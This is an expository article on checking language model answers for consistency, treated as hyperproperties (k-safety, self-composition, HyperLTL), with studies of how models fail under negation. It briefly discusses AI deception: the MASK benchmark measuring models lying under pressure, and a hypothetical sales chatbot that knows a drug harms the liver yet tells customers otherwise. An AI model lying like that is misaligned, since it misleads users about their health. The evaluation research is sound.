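# Consistency of language model assertions as a checkable hyperproperty

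## Why check a model's answers against each other

A language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. People ask chatbots that run on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, about medicines, court cases and the outcome of elections. When a model answers by putting a sentence forward as true, that sentence is an assertion. An examiner can check assertions for consistency by asking the model several related questions and looking for answers that cannot all be right. Unlike comparing assertions with the facts, this doesn't require an answer key, which often nobody has.

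The facts needed to check a model's answer may not be known yet, as with any forecast, or the examiner may be unable to judge them. What the model takes to be true is usually hidden too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for the field, calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

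Two answers can be seen to conflict even when the correct answers are unknown. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a forecasting model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup at 50%. The model must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win the cup without doing so. If it gives 40%, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. This is clear years before the tournament, although the conflict doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

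Consistency checks can find errors even in a system that is better than its examiner. Leela Chess Zero is a superhuman chess engine, so a person who disputes its evaluation of a position is probably wrong. But rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the value of a position without pawns or castling rights. Fluri and colleagues gave the engine 200,000 such positions along with rotations and mirror images of them. In 0.09% of cases, its evaluations of equivalent positions differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Finding these roughly 180 cases took no skill at chess, and in each one the engine must have misjudged at least one version of the position.

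A consistency rule is about how a model's answers relate to each other, so no single answer can break it. Computer scientists call a requirement on a whole set of answers a hyperproperty.

### One medicine, four statements

Take an invented medicine, M, still in clinical trials, so that nobody knows all its effects. An examiner wants the model's verdict on four statements:

- the statement: M can damage the liver.
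- its negation: M cannot damage the liver.
- a rewording: Liver damage is a possible side effect of M.
- a consequence: M can damage at least one organ.

A verdict is the examiner's reading of the model's answer to a statement, expressed either as yes, no or a refusal, or as a probability of yes.

Negation consistency requires opposite verdicts on the statement and its negation, or probabilities that sum to 1. Paraphrase invariance requires the same verdict on the statement and the rewording. Coherence requires that all the verdicts could be true together. A model that answers yes on the liver must therefore answer yes on organs, and a model that gives probabilities must give organ damage at least the probability it gives liver damage. A no on the liver leaves the organ question open, because M might damage the kidneys but not the liver.

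Suppose the model assigns probability 0.7 to the statement, 0.5 to the negation, 0.65 to the rewording and 0.6 to the consequence. An examiner who knows nothing about M can see that the first two should add up to 1, not 1.2, and that organ damage can't be less likely than liver damage. The rewording differs from the statement by 0.05, which the examiner might put down to noise.

Current models do fail at things this simple. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and, separately, on the same questions with a "not" in them. When the original answer was right, the models gave it again for the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%. These were open questions, and people rarely ask for a city that is not the capital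 of Spain, so the figures don't show how often a model would contradict itself on yes-or-no questions about M. They do show that a model can answer a question correctly and still contradict that answer when asked the negated version.

### Truth, honesty, accuracy and consistency

People often confuse four requirements one can place on a model's answers. To distinguish them, suppose that M damages the liver.

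An assertion is true if it matches the facts. M can damage the liver, so a model's answer that it can is true, even if it was a lucky guess.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the system's own model of the world. A language model that learned about the drug M only from the manufacturer's optimistic early reports may believe that the drug is harmless and say so, giving an answer that is honest but false. They point out that a system can always be honest, even with limited knowledge, but may not be able to give a true answer.

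Accuracy of belief measures whether a model's beliefs match the world, regardless of what it asserts. The model behind a manufacturer's sales chatbot might correctly believe that M harms the liver but tell customers the opposite. Its belief would be accurate even though its assertion was false and dishonest.

A consistency check compares assertions only with other assertions. A model that answers yes to both "M can damage the liver" and "M cannot damage the liver" is inconsistent, whatever it believes and whatever M does to the liver. The sales chatbot can answer no, yes, no and no to the four statements and be consistent, and the model that trusted the early reports can give the same answers. Because the check uses only the answers, a consistent liar and a consistently mistaken model both pass.

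*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy, using checkable propositions such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model under pressure to misstate the fact. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two related questions. If the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral answers, the benchmark counts it as a lie. Across 27 models, the newest from early 2025, those with more training compute had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The benchmark infers beliefs from consistency, so when the neutral answers disagree, it records that the model has no belief. If a model told the same lie in all its neutral answers, the benchmark would record the lie as its belief.

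Some philosophers doubt that a model can assert anything. On the usual account, someone who asserts a sentence presents themselves as believing it or having grounds for it, which is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though both halves may be true. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with reading a sentence aloud, which commits the reader to nothing. Consistency checking can leave the dispute open, since two opposite sentences cannot both be true no matter what produced them. But the examiner still needs to distinguish asserting from reciting, because a model that writes a stage villain's line denying M's side effects has not contradicted its own earlier warning.

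### Reading a verdict off a model

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before producing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Several methods can turn these probabilities into a yes or a no.

The simplest way to get an answer from a model is greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token and the examiner reads the resulting text. This gives one verdict per question but doesn't show how close the call was, since a yes with probability 0.51 looks the same as a yes with probability 0.99.

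Alternatively, the software can draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the examiner can ask many times and count the answers. The draw depends on the sampling temperature, T. At T = 1 the software uses the probabilities as the model computed them. At other values above zero it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so low temperatures make the most likely token even more likely. T = 0 means greedy choice. A model with 0.68 on yes and 0.32 on no will answer yes in about 82% of draws at T = 0.5, so a share of yes answers means little without the temperature. The number of draws also matters. With ten draws from an even split, the standard error is about 0.16, so shares of 0.6 for the statement about M and 0.5 for its negation would be no evidence of a clash.

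Anyone with access to the model's internal numbers can skip the drawing and read the probability directly. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, adds up the probabilities of all first tokens that begin a yes (upper or lower case, with or without a leading space) to get a total Y, does the same for no to get a total N, and takes the logarithm of their ratio, called the log-odds:

$$\ell = \log \frac{Y}{N}$$

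The probability of yes is then 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). If the yes tokens have a total probability of 0.65 and the no tokens 0.30, ℓ is 0.77 and the probability of yes is 0.68. The formula ignores the remaining 0.05, which is on tokens that begin other replies. This can be very misleading when a model usually gives some other reply. For example, a model with 0.07 on yes, 0.03 on no and 0.90 on tokens that begin a refusal gets a probability of 0.70 for yes, although it would rarely say yes.

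According to *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026), the probability of an answer's first token can also overstate the probability of the whole answer, but never understate it, because the model may start with that token and then write something else. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the first-token reading and the written answer disagreed more than 60% of the time on one dataset of subjective questions.

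The wording of a question can also cause a reply to be misread. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages on short moral stories. They read many of the replies twice, once by the opening yes or no and once by having another model judge the whole sentence. The two readings disagreed in 3.3% of replies to a plain question ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and in 31.3% of replies to a negative one ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). A closer audit of those conflicts supported the whole-sentence reading at least 93% of the time. The models' judgments had mostly stayed the same, but the meaning of "yes" had changed. An examiner who asks "Can't M damage the liver?" may therefore record a contradiction that comes only from the question's grammar. Questions like "Is it not correct that…?" can also push a model toward agreeing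 with the questioner. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses "Is it true that…?" and "Is it false that…?" as the more neutral pair.

Some randomness remains even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and that batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. One experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows only that this can change a model's answer. Qwen3-8B's greedy output for a fixed prompt differed from the 58th token onward when the prompt ran in a batch of eight instead of alone, but batches of 32 and 128 changed nothing. To see whether such randomness could explain the conflicting answers they had found in 2023, Fluri and colleagues asked OpenAI's models the same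 forecasting question four times. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large disagreements between reworded questions.

### Why each question gets a fresh conversation

A chatbot's earlier answers are part of the text it continues. If the examiner asks about M's liver damage and then, in the same conversation, about the negation, the model can fit its second answer to its first. Agreement that appears only within one conversation may be no more than this. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models' descriptions of themselves predict their behaviour, runs each test both in a single thread and in separate ones, on the reasoning that only agreement that persists across separate threads points to something stable in the model.

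Earlier answers also distort later ones in less obvious ways. Armstrong fixed a model's first answer about a subject ("Is chess a sport?") to either yes or no and measured how the log-odds changed on a different question about the same subject ("Is chess physically demanding?"). The two conversations differed by only one token, yet the second answer shifted in all 22 open-weight models. The survey questions were mostly matters of opinion, so answers about facts may shift less.

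Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had twelve models judge code, forum comments and meals, either in a clean conversation or after a run of mostly yes or mostly no verdicts. The history moved the probability of a no by about five percentage points on average, and by about twice as much on items where the model had been unsure. Five earlier verdicts had as large an effect as fifty. The estimate is fragile because the program that sorted replies into yes and no could not classify about 7% of them, and if all of those had gone against the effect, it would have shrunk to almost nothing. Still, a tendency to repeat earlier verdicts matters for consistency checks because a consistent model has to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Asking both in one conversation can therefore create contradictions as well as hide them. Temkit recommends a fresh context for every item, which requires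 little beyond the extra calls.

### Testing on samples and proving for all inputs

Suppose an examiner puts a statement and its negation to a model for each of a thousand medicines. One contradiction would refute the claim that the model is always consistent, but finding none would not prove it, because the model might still contradict itself on another medicine or on an odd phrasing of the same question. If the thousand were a random sample, finding none would let the examiner say with 95% confidence that the contradiction rate is below about 0.3%, but only for questions drawn the same way. A proof would instead reason from the model's parameters, or from how the system around it works, to a conclusion about every input in a stated set, including untested ones. People call both the statistical bound and the proof a certificate, so it helps to ask which one is meant. Proofs are much harder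 to get. Fluri and colleagues note that proving consistency is hard for most properties, and that even checking whether small adversarial changes to an input can alter a network's output is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

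## Hyperproperties: requirements on sets of answers

An examiner needs an exact consistency rule to prove that a model is consistent, or to work out how many answers it takes to prove that it isn't. Computer security has a way to state such a rule, because many of its policies also concern how a system's runs compare with each other. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) named these requirements and sorted them by what it takes to refute them. The paper is about programs and secrets, but applying its definitions to a language model takes little more than deciding what counts as one run.

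### Traces, trace properties and hyperproperties

Clarkson and Schneider describe a run of a system as a sequence of states, which they call a trace. If a run ends, they repeat its final state forever, so every complete trace is infinite. They model a system as the set of all traces it can produce.

A trace property is also a set of traces, those that a rule permits. A system satisfies the property if all its traces are in that set. One of their examples is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. An auditor can check each run on its own by looking for a network write that follows a file read.

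Noninterference, a standard confidentiality policy, requires that the actions of users with high security clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Wayne's *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* gives the example of a social network on which Alice has hidden her friend list. A visitor opens the page about the friendship between Alice and Eve, sees Bob listed as a mutual friend, and so learns that Bob is on the hidden list. That page view looks harmless on its own. It is a leak because the visitor would have seen a different page if Alice had not befriended Bob, so identifying it requires comparing two runs.

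A policy like this has to specify which sets of traces are acceptable, so Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces. A system T satisfies a trace property P if T ⊆ P, and a hyperproperty H if T ∈ H. Any trace property P is equivalent to the hyperproperty containing all subsets of P.

### Hypersafety and k-safety

A safety property forbids a "bad thing" that an observer can detect in finite time and that no later event can repair. A network write after a file read is an example, since nothing can unsend the data. For hyperproperties, the bad thing is a finite set M of finite traces. Write M ≤ T if every trace in M is the beginning of some trace in T. A hyperproperty H is then hypersafety if every system that violates it contains such a bad thing:

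$$T \notin H \;\Rightarrow\; \exists M:\; M \le T \,\wedge\, \forall T'\,(M \le T' \Rightarrow T' \notin H)$$

The last part means that any system that can produce the runs in M violates H, whatever other runs it can produce. If every violation of H contains a bad thing of at most k traces, H is a k-safety hyperproperty. Ordinary safety properties are the case k = 1.

Clarkson and Schneider illustrate k-safety with secret sharing. A system splits a secret into k shares, and anyone who has all k can reconstruct it. The policy is that the system must never output all k shares over all its runs combined. If each run outputs only one share, k runs that output different shares show a violation, but fewer runs don't, because the system might never output the remaining shares.

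They also prove that removing traces from a system that satisfies a safety hyperproperty cannot make the system violate it, because any bad thing in the smaller set of traces would also be in the larger one.

### The consistency rules as formulas

For a language model, let a trace be one prompt and the model's finished answer in a fresh conversation. Clarkson and Schneider describe an observer who can reset a system at any time and so collect a finite set of runs. An examiner who opens a new conversation for every question is such an observer.

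Write q(t) for the statement that the prompt in trace t puts to the model, and v(t) for the verdict. Let A be the set of traces in T whose verdict is yes or no, leaving out refusals. Negation consistency is

$$\forall t,t' \in A:\; q(t') = \neg q(t) \;\Rightarrow\; v(t') \neq v(t)$$

Paraphrase invariance, with ≡ between statements that mean the same, is

$$\forall t,t' \in A:\; q(t') \equiv q(t) \;\Rightarrow\; v(t') = v(t)$$

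Coherence is

$$\exists w\; \forall t \in A:\; v(t) = \text{yes} \;\Leftrightarrow\; w \models q(t)$$

Here w is a possible world, meaning an assignment of true or false to every basic statement, and w ⊨ q(t) means that the statement q(t) is true in w.

Negation consistency and paraphrase invariance are both 2-safety properties, because two conflicting answers are enough to violate either one and no further answer can undo the violation. Paraphrase invariance closely resembles observational determinism, a security property that requires any two runs with the same public input to look the same to a user with low clearance. Paraphrase invariance requires any two runs whose inputs have the same meaning to give the same verdict.

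The conjunction check is a 3-safety property that requires a model to answer yes to "φ and ψ" exactly when it answers yes to φ and yes to ψ. Suppose a model answers yes to "M can damage the liver" and to "M can damage the kidneys", but no to the two joined with "and". Any two of these answers could be right together, but the three cannot all be right.

The same counting works for probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) defines a check by two relations, one among n questions and one among the n forecasts. If the questions satisfy the first relation, the forecasts must satisfy the second. Any such check is an n-safety property, because n forecasts are enough to show a violation. The table lists the paper's ten checks, where F(P) is the forecaster's probability for P and F(Q | P) is its probability for Q given that P happens.

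| Check | Requirement | Answers that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $F(P) + F(\neg P) = 1$ | 2 |
| Paraphrase (P and Q mean the same) | $F(P) = F(Q)$ | 2 |
| Consequence (P implies Q) | $F(P) \le F(Q)$ | 2 |
| And | $\max(F(P)+F(Q)-1,\,0) \le F(P \wedge Q) \le \min(F(P),F(Q))$ | 3 |
| Or | $\max(F(P),F(Q)) \le F(P \vee Q) \le \min(1,\,F(P)+F(Q))$ | 3 |
| But | $F(P \vee Q) = F(P) + F(\neg P \wedge Q)$ | 3 |
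| Cond | $F(P)\,F(Q \mid P) = F(P \wedge Q)$ | 3 |
| AndOr | $F(P)+F(Q) = F(P \vee Q) + F(P \wedge Q)$ | 4 |
| CondCond | $F(P)\,F(Q \mid P)\,F(R \mid P \wedge Q) = F(P \wedge Q \wedge R)$ | 4 |
| ExpEvidence | $F(P) = F(P \mid Q)\,F(Q) + F(P \mid \neg Q)\,(1-F(Q))$ | 4 |

These numbers are upper limits. Two answers are enough to show that a forecaster fails the And check if it gives "P and Q" a higher probability than P. But if it gives 0.8 to P, 0.7 to Q and 0.4 to "P and Q", the examiner needs all three answers to show the failure, since the last should be at least 0.5.

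### How many answers prove incoherence

Coherence is a requirement on all of a model's verdicts together. Whether a few answers are always enough to show a violation depends on whether the model may refuse to answer.

Suppose a model answers yes or no to every formula built from basic statements with "not" and "and", which are enough to express "or" and "if". If it answers yes to "not φ" exactly when it answers no to φ, and it passes the conjunction check for every pair of formulas, then all its verdicts are coherent. To prove this, let w be the world in which a basic statement is true exactly when the model answers yes to it. The verdicts on basic statements match w by construction. If the verdicts on φ and ψ match w, the two rules force the verdicts on "not φ" and "φ and ψ" to match it too. Every formula is built in finitely many such steps, so every verdict matches w.

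So an incoherent model that answers everything must break the rule for "not", which two answers can show, or the rule for "and", which three can show. Three traces are therefore always enough to show incoherence, and coherence is 3-safety for such a model. Coherence is also 3-safety for a forecaster F that gives every formula a number from 0 to 1. F is coherent exactly when it gives 1 to every formula that is true in all worlds and F(φ or ψ) = F(φ) + F(ψ) whenever φ and ψ exclude each other.

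Comparing two traces at a time would not be enough to check consistency. A model could always give the majority opinion of three doctors, each of whom has a coherent view. One thinks that M can damage only the liver, another only the kidneys, and the third both. The majority says yes to the liver, yes to the kidneys and no to the claim that M can damage both, which is incoherent. Yet any two majorities among three doctors share at least one doctor, and both answers are true if that doctor's view is correct. So no two of the model's answers ever contradict each other.

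Three answers are enough to prove this kind of inconsistency, but finding them may take more questions. Suppose a model says of each of 100 medicines that it is safe for the liver, and also says yes to "not all 100 are safe for the liver". These 101 answers can't all be right. To find a shorter proof, the examiner asks whether medicines 1 to 100 are all safe. A yes contradicts the "not all" answer. After a no, the examiner asks about medicines 1 to 50, then about 1 to 75 if the model says yes or 1 to 25 if it says no, and keeps halving the range. At most seven of these halving questions are needed to find a number i where the model says yes to the first i medicines together and no to the first i + 1. Those two answers and its yes to medicine i + 1 alone can't all be right.

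### Refusals remove the limit

Now suppose the model refuses every question about several medicines together, except that it answers yes to "not all 100 are safe". The 101 answers still can't all be right, but any 100 of them can. Without the answer about medicine 37, for instance, medicine 37 may be the unsafe one, and without the "not all" answer every medicine may be safe. The refusals don't help the examiner, because a refusal is consistent with any facts. A proof of incoherence therefore needs all 101 answers, or n + 1 for n medicines. For every k, some incoherent model of this kind has no proof using k or fewer answers, so coherence is not k-safety for any k once a model may refuse.

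It is still hypersafety because, by the compactness theorem, any infinite set of formulas that can't all be true together has a finite subset that can't either. So every incoherent model has a finite proof of its incoherence, though there is no limit on the proof's length.

Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example, the policy that, for every k, a system cannot output all k shares of a secret split k ways. (Their formula takes the union of the policies for each k, but their description requires all of them to hold, which is the intersection.) Any violation consists of finitely many shares, but no fixed number of shares is enough for every violation, because a secret can always be split into more. Likewise, the answers about single medicines don't show a violation until all of them have been given.

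If the questions involve only n basic statements, the number of answers needed to prove incoherence is again limited, to at most 2ⁿ. These statements can be true or false in 2ⁿ combinations, and an incoherent set of verdicts rules out all of them. Picking one answer to rule out each combination gives such a proof. Sometimes all 2ⁿ answers are needed. Suppose a model says yes to "L or K", "L or not K", "not L or K" and "not L or not K", where L is liver damage and K is kidney damage, and refuses everything else. Any three of these answers can be true together, but all four can't. With 20 basic statements the limit is 1,048,576 answers, compared with three for a model that never refuses.

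A model that refuses everything counts as coherent, so one might also require the model to answer every formula. This requirement by itself isn't hypersafety, because removing traces can violate it, and an examiner with a finite record can't conclude from a missing answer that the model would never give one. Clarkson and Schneider had the same problem with the original version of noninterference, which also requires the system to be deterministic. They solved it by defining hypersafety relative to a class of systems. If the class contains only models that give exactly one answer to each prompt, a single refusal refutes the claim that a model answers everything, and "answers every formula and is coherent" is 3-safety relative to that class.

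### Self-composition

Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking a k-safety hyperproperty is no different in kind from checking an ordinary safety property. For a system S, let Sᵏ be the system whose traces consist of k traces of S side by side, so that each state of Sᵏ is a list of k states of S. For every k-safety hyperproperty K there is a safety property K′ such that

$$S \models K \;\Leftrightarrow\; S^k \models K'$$

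The proof constructs K′ from the bad sets of at most k traces. It lays the traces of each bad set side by side to form a bad combined trace, and K′ contains exactly the combined traces that do not begin with any bad one. S violates K when it can produce all the traces in some bad set, which is when Sᵏ has a combined trace outside K′. Bueno and Clarkson have also verified the theorem with the proof assistant Isabelle.

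For negation consistency, each trace of S² records two prompts and two verdicts. The verdicts must differ if the second statement is the negation of the first, and an auditor can check each record on its own. Wayne uses the same method on a small program in which two threads each read a counter, add one and write the result back. The counter ends at 1 or 2 depending on the threads' timing, and the requirement is that it always end at the same number. TLA+, the specification language Wayne uses, can only describe single runs, so Wayne ran two copies of the program side by side and required their counters to end equal. The checking software found a combined run that ended with 1 in one copy and 2 in the other.

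This makes it possible to use an invariance argument, the usual proof method for safety properties. The proof requires a condition that holds at the start, is preserved by every step and excludes the bad thing. Clarkson and Schneider found no comparably complete method for safety hyperproperties that aren't k-safety for any k, such as coherence for a model that may refuse. Even where the theorem applies, the combined system can be very large. A million prompts give 10¹² ordered pairs and 10¹⁸ triples, although the negation rule concerns only pairs of a statement and its negation. Proofs about neural networks use the same construction, with copies of the network instead of the program.

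### Logics for writing hyperproperties down

Engineers usually write requirements on runs in a temporal logic, so that software can check them. In linear temporal logic (LTL), G means "at every moment from now on" and X means "at the next moment", but a formula is about one trace at a time. Other standard logics do quantify over runs but, as Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A temporal logic of security*, explain, only one run is in scope at any place in a formula, so the formula can't compare two. Their answer was HyperLTL, which begins a formula with quantifiers over several traces. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, gave it its present notation, in which each elementary proposition carries the name of its trace. If p is the public input and r the system's reply, observational determinism is

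$$\forall \pi.\,\forall \pi'.\; (p_\pi \leftrightarrow p_{\pi'}) \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,(r_\pi \leftrightarrow r_{\pi'})$$

Negation consistency over a list of N statements fits the same mould. Treat each trace as a prompt followed by a verdict, let sᵢ mean that the prompt is statement i, and let nᵢ mean that it is the negation of statement i:

$$\forall \pi.\,\forall \pi'.\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{N} \Big( (s_i)_\pi \wedge (n_i)_{\pi'} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg\big((\text{yes}_\pi \wedge \text{yes}_{\pi'}) \vee (\text{no}_\pi \wedge \text{no}_{\pi'})\big) \Big)$$

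Some requirements need "there exists" as well as "for all". An example is the rule that whenever a model refuses a question in one wording, there is another wording that it answers. An examiner who has tried fifty wordings without getting an answer has not refuted this rule, because the fifty-first might work.

A program can always decide whether a HyperLTL formula holds for a system with finitely many states. According to Finkbeiner's survey *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), checking a formula that contains only "for all" takes memory that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. With one switch between "for all" and "there exists", the memory grows polynomially, and every further switch adds an exponential. But a language model's states would include every text it can read or write, so checking even the "for all" formulas is infeasible. Clarkson and colleagues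 called their own checking algorithm "impractical for real-world programs", which are far smaller. People can instead write proofs by hand and have a computer check the steps, but *Formalization of security* (2026), a survey, finds that few such projects deal with hyperproperties. One that does is Dardinier and Müller's Hyper Hoare Logic, a system of rules for proving hyperproperties of programs. So for language models, HyperLTL is mainly useful for stating requirements unambiguously. It also has limits as a language for consistency. If a formula with k "for all" quantifiers and no others is false, k traces are enough to refute it, so no such formula can express coherence for a model that may refuse.

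### When answers are sampled

Everything so far assumed one answer per prompt. When software draws tokens at random, the set T contains every answer that could come up. A language model's last step gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software discards unlikely tokens, both yes and no are possible answers to nearly any statement. If negation consistency is a rule about possible answers, practically every sampled model violates it, so the rule can't distinguish careful models from careless ones. Paleka and colleagues note that forecasts vary between runs even for the same question, and that an election model isn't worthless just because it gives 48% on one run and 50% on the next. They measure the size of an inconsistency and count a check as failed only above a threshold. For negation, the threshold is about the inconsistency produced by assigning 0.5 to a statement and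 0.6 to its negation.

Another option is to limit how often contradictions occur, for instance to 1% of the times that the examiner draws an answer to a statement and an answer to its negation. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a similar policy, which requires a service's mean response time over all its runs to be at most one second. No finite set of slow runs refutes this policy, because the system may have other runs fast enough to bring the mean down. They use the term hyperliveness for hyperproperties like this, where any finite record can be extended to satisfy the requirement. In the same way, ten contradictions in ten draws don't strictly refute the 1% limit. If the limit held and the draws were independent, the probability of that result would be at most 10⁻²⁰, so any sensible examiner would reject the model. But that decision would rest on statistics and carry some chance of error,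 whereas a 2-safety rule would have allowed a proof.

Wayne remarks that people usually study averages, such as mean response time, as probabilities attached to a single run. Self-composition allows the same for contradictions. If one combined run draws an answer to a statement and an answer to its negation, the contradiction rate is the probability that the two answers contradict each other, and an examiner can estimate it by repeating the run.

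If an examiner has access to the model's internal numbers, each trace can record the probability of yes. The rule that the probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to 1 is then 2-safety again, so two traces can refute it. Clarkson and Schneider reach a similar result for a probabilistic version of noninterference, using traces that record the probability of each step. That version is hypersafety if the system has finitely many states, because a finite set of traces then fixes the relevant probabilities, but it may not be if there are infinitely many. A language model whose answers have a maximum length can give only finitely many answers, but there can be too many to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 20 tokens, and the exact probability of yes is a sum over all those that amount to a yes. Reading only the first token's probability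 avoids the sum but can misjudge the whole answer.

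## Negation consistency

The negation rule has a yes/no form, which requires opposite verdicts on a statement P and its negation ¬P, and a probability form, F(P) + F(¬P) = 1. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, measure failures by the complement discrepancy, which is how far the sum misses 1:

$$\delta = F(P) + F(\neg P) - 1$$

The model that gave 0.7 to the statement about M's liver damage and 0.5 to its negation has a δ of 0.2. Anyone who bought bets on both statements at those prices would lose 0.2 whichever statement is true. A negative δ means that the two probabilities sum to less than 1.

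The yes/no and probability forms can disagree. Suppose the examiner reads any probability above 0.5 as a yes. If a model gives a statement 0.95 and its negation 0.45, it passes the yes/no form, although the probabilities sum to 1.4. If it gives them 0.52 and 0.51, it fails with two yeses, although the sum is only 0.03 above 1. So the yes/no form can reject small errors when the model is nearly undecided and accept large ones when it is confident. Both forms also pass a model that reverses all of its beliefs.

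### Writing a true negation

The rule applies only if P and ¬P are contradictories, meaning that ¬P is true exactly when P is false. "The tea is hot" and "The tea is cold" are contraries, which can't both be true but can both be false, as when the tea is lukewarm. "Likely" and "unlikely" are also contraries, since an event with an even chance is neither. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the percentages that people and 19 models assign to such words, and the models' percentages for opposite words came closer to adding up to 100 than people's did.

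An examiner who needs a statement's contradictory can easily write a contrary instead. Catalán Gris and Gerdes, in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, needed a false counterpart for each of 235 statements from articles on syntax. They note that many of the counterparts they adopted are contraries, because strict negations of hedged claims often sound trivial or unnatural. They also used software to write simple negations. For the claim that in Warlpiri, an Australian language, "all intransitive verbs combine with an absolutive subject", the software produced "intransitive verbs do not combine with an absolutive subject". If half the verbs did, both sentences would be false. The strict negation is that not all of them do.

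Negating a sentence that contains "all" can be ambiguous because of scope, meaning how much of the sentence the "not" covers. "All the patients did not recover" can mean that none recovered or only that some didn't. Verbs like "may" cause the same problem. "M may not damage the liver" usually means that M might not damage it, which is compatible with "M may damage the liver", so a model can consistently answer yes to both.

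"The manufacturer has stopped hiding M's liver data" and "The manufacturer has not stopped hiding M's liver data" both presuppose that it once hid the data, so a model that believes it never did may reject both. Vague words cause a similar problem. A model that rejects both "M is a strong drug" and "M is not a strong drug" may only mean that M is a borderline case, and the examiner can avoid this ambiguity by naming a measurable threshold. People also use "not" to object to a choice of words, as in "M doesn't harm the liver, it destroys it", which does not mean that the liver is fine.

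*BeliefScope* (2026) puts "It is not the case that" in front of the whole statement, which makes the scope of the negation clear but the English stilted. Its instructions also tell the model to give the probability of the exact sentence shown, since it might otherwise give that of the original. The prefix creates a double negative when the original statement already contains "not".

### When two noes are legitimate

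Which pairs of answers count as violations depends on how the two sentences relate:

| Relation | Example | Two yeses | Two noes | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictories | M can damage the liver / It is not the case that M can damage the liver | Violation | Violation | Sum to 1 |
| Contraries | M always damages the liver / M never damages the liver | Violation | Legitimate | Sum to at most 1 |
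| Subcontraries (at least one is true) | M harms some patients' livers / M leaves some patients' livers unharmed | Legitimate | Violation | Sum to at least 1 |
| Shared presupposition | The manufacturer has stopped hiding the data / has not stopped hiding the data | Violation | Legitimate if it never hid any | Sum to at most 1 |

A model may also answer "no" to both a claim and its negation because of the answer format. If it can't tell whether M harms the liver, it may use "no" to mean "I can't confirm that", and it can answer more accurately only if the examiner offers a third option.

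Sometimes "cannot be determined" is the right answer. Suppose a regulator will approve drug M if it rejects a rival drug, N, and will approve N if it rejects M. The rules allow it to approve either drug and reject the other, so they don't settle whether it approves M. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested models on problems like this, in which statements depend on each other's negations. When the prompt didn't say how to interpret "not", two frontier models agreed on all 120 items. They answered "cannot be determined" wherever the consistent solutions differed or no solution existed.

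### Answers that survive a "not"

In 2020, Kassner and Schütze found that language models completed "Birds can…" and "Birds cannot…" in much the same way. Later chat models still had trouble with negation. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, inserted a single "not" into answers, summaries and other texts so that true ones became false and false ones true. They asked models to judge whether each text was faithful to the facts. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did worse on the negated texts in 17 of 18 comparisons. On dialogue, for example, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 78% to 45%. The models also tended to call negated texts false even when they were true.

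Yoon and colleagues found that newer models answered negated questions with the correct answer to the original question. The models did this more often when they had been more confident of the original answer. They also favoured certain answers to negated questions, and repeated the original answer most often when it was one of these. A model that favours Paris, for example, may do well on "What is not the capital of Spain?" and badly on "What is not the capital of France?"

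### Five ways to ask

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tests 29 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone who is probably going to a party might be there. It asks each question in five wordings, each with a negated version. The table gives the share of correct answers across all the models.

| Question | Negated version | Correct | Correct when negated |
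|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that…? | Is it false that…? | 71.0% | 58.4% |
| Is it correct that…? | Is it incorrect that…? | 69.9% | 56.0% |
| Is it probable that…? | Is it not probable that…? | 71.4% | 56.5% |
| Is it valid to conclude that…? | Is it invalid to conclude that…? | 67.6% | 48.8% |
| Does it follow that…? | Does it not follow that…? | 67.7% | 29.2% |

These accuracy figures also give a lower bound on the rate of inconsistency. A question and its negated version have opposite right answers, so a model that gives opposite answers is either right on both or wrong on both. Accuracy can therefore differ between the two columns only because of pairs where the model gave the same answer twice, or because of unclear replies, which were about 3% of the total. So the models gave the same answer twice to roughly 10% or more of the "true"/"false" pairs and to at least a third of the "follow"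 pairs.
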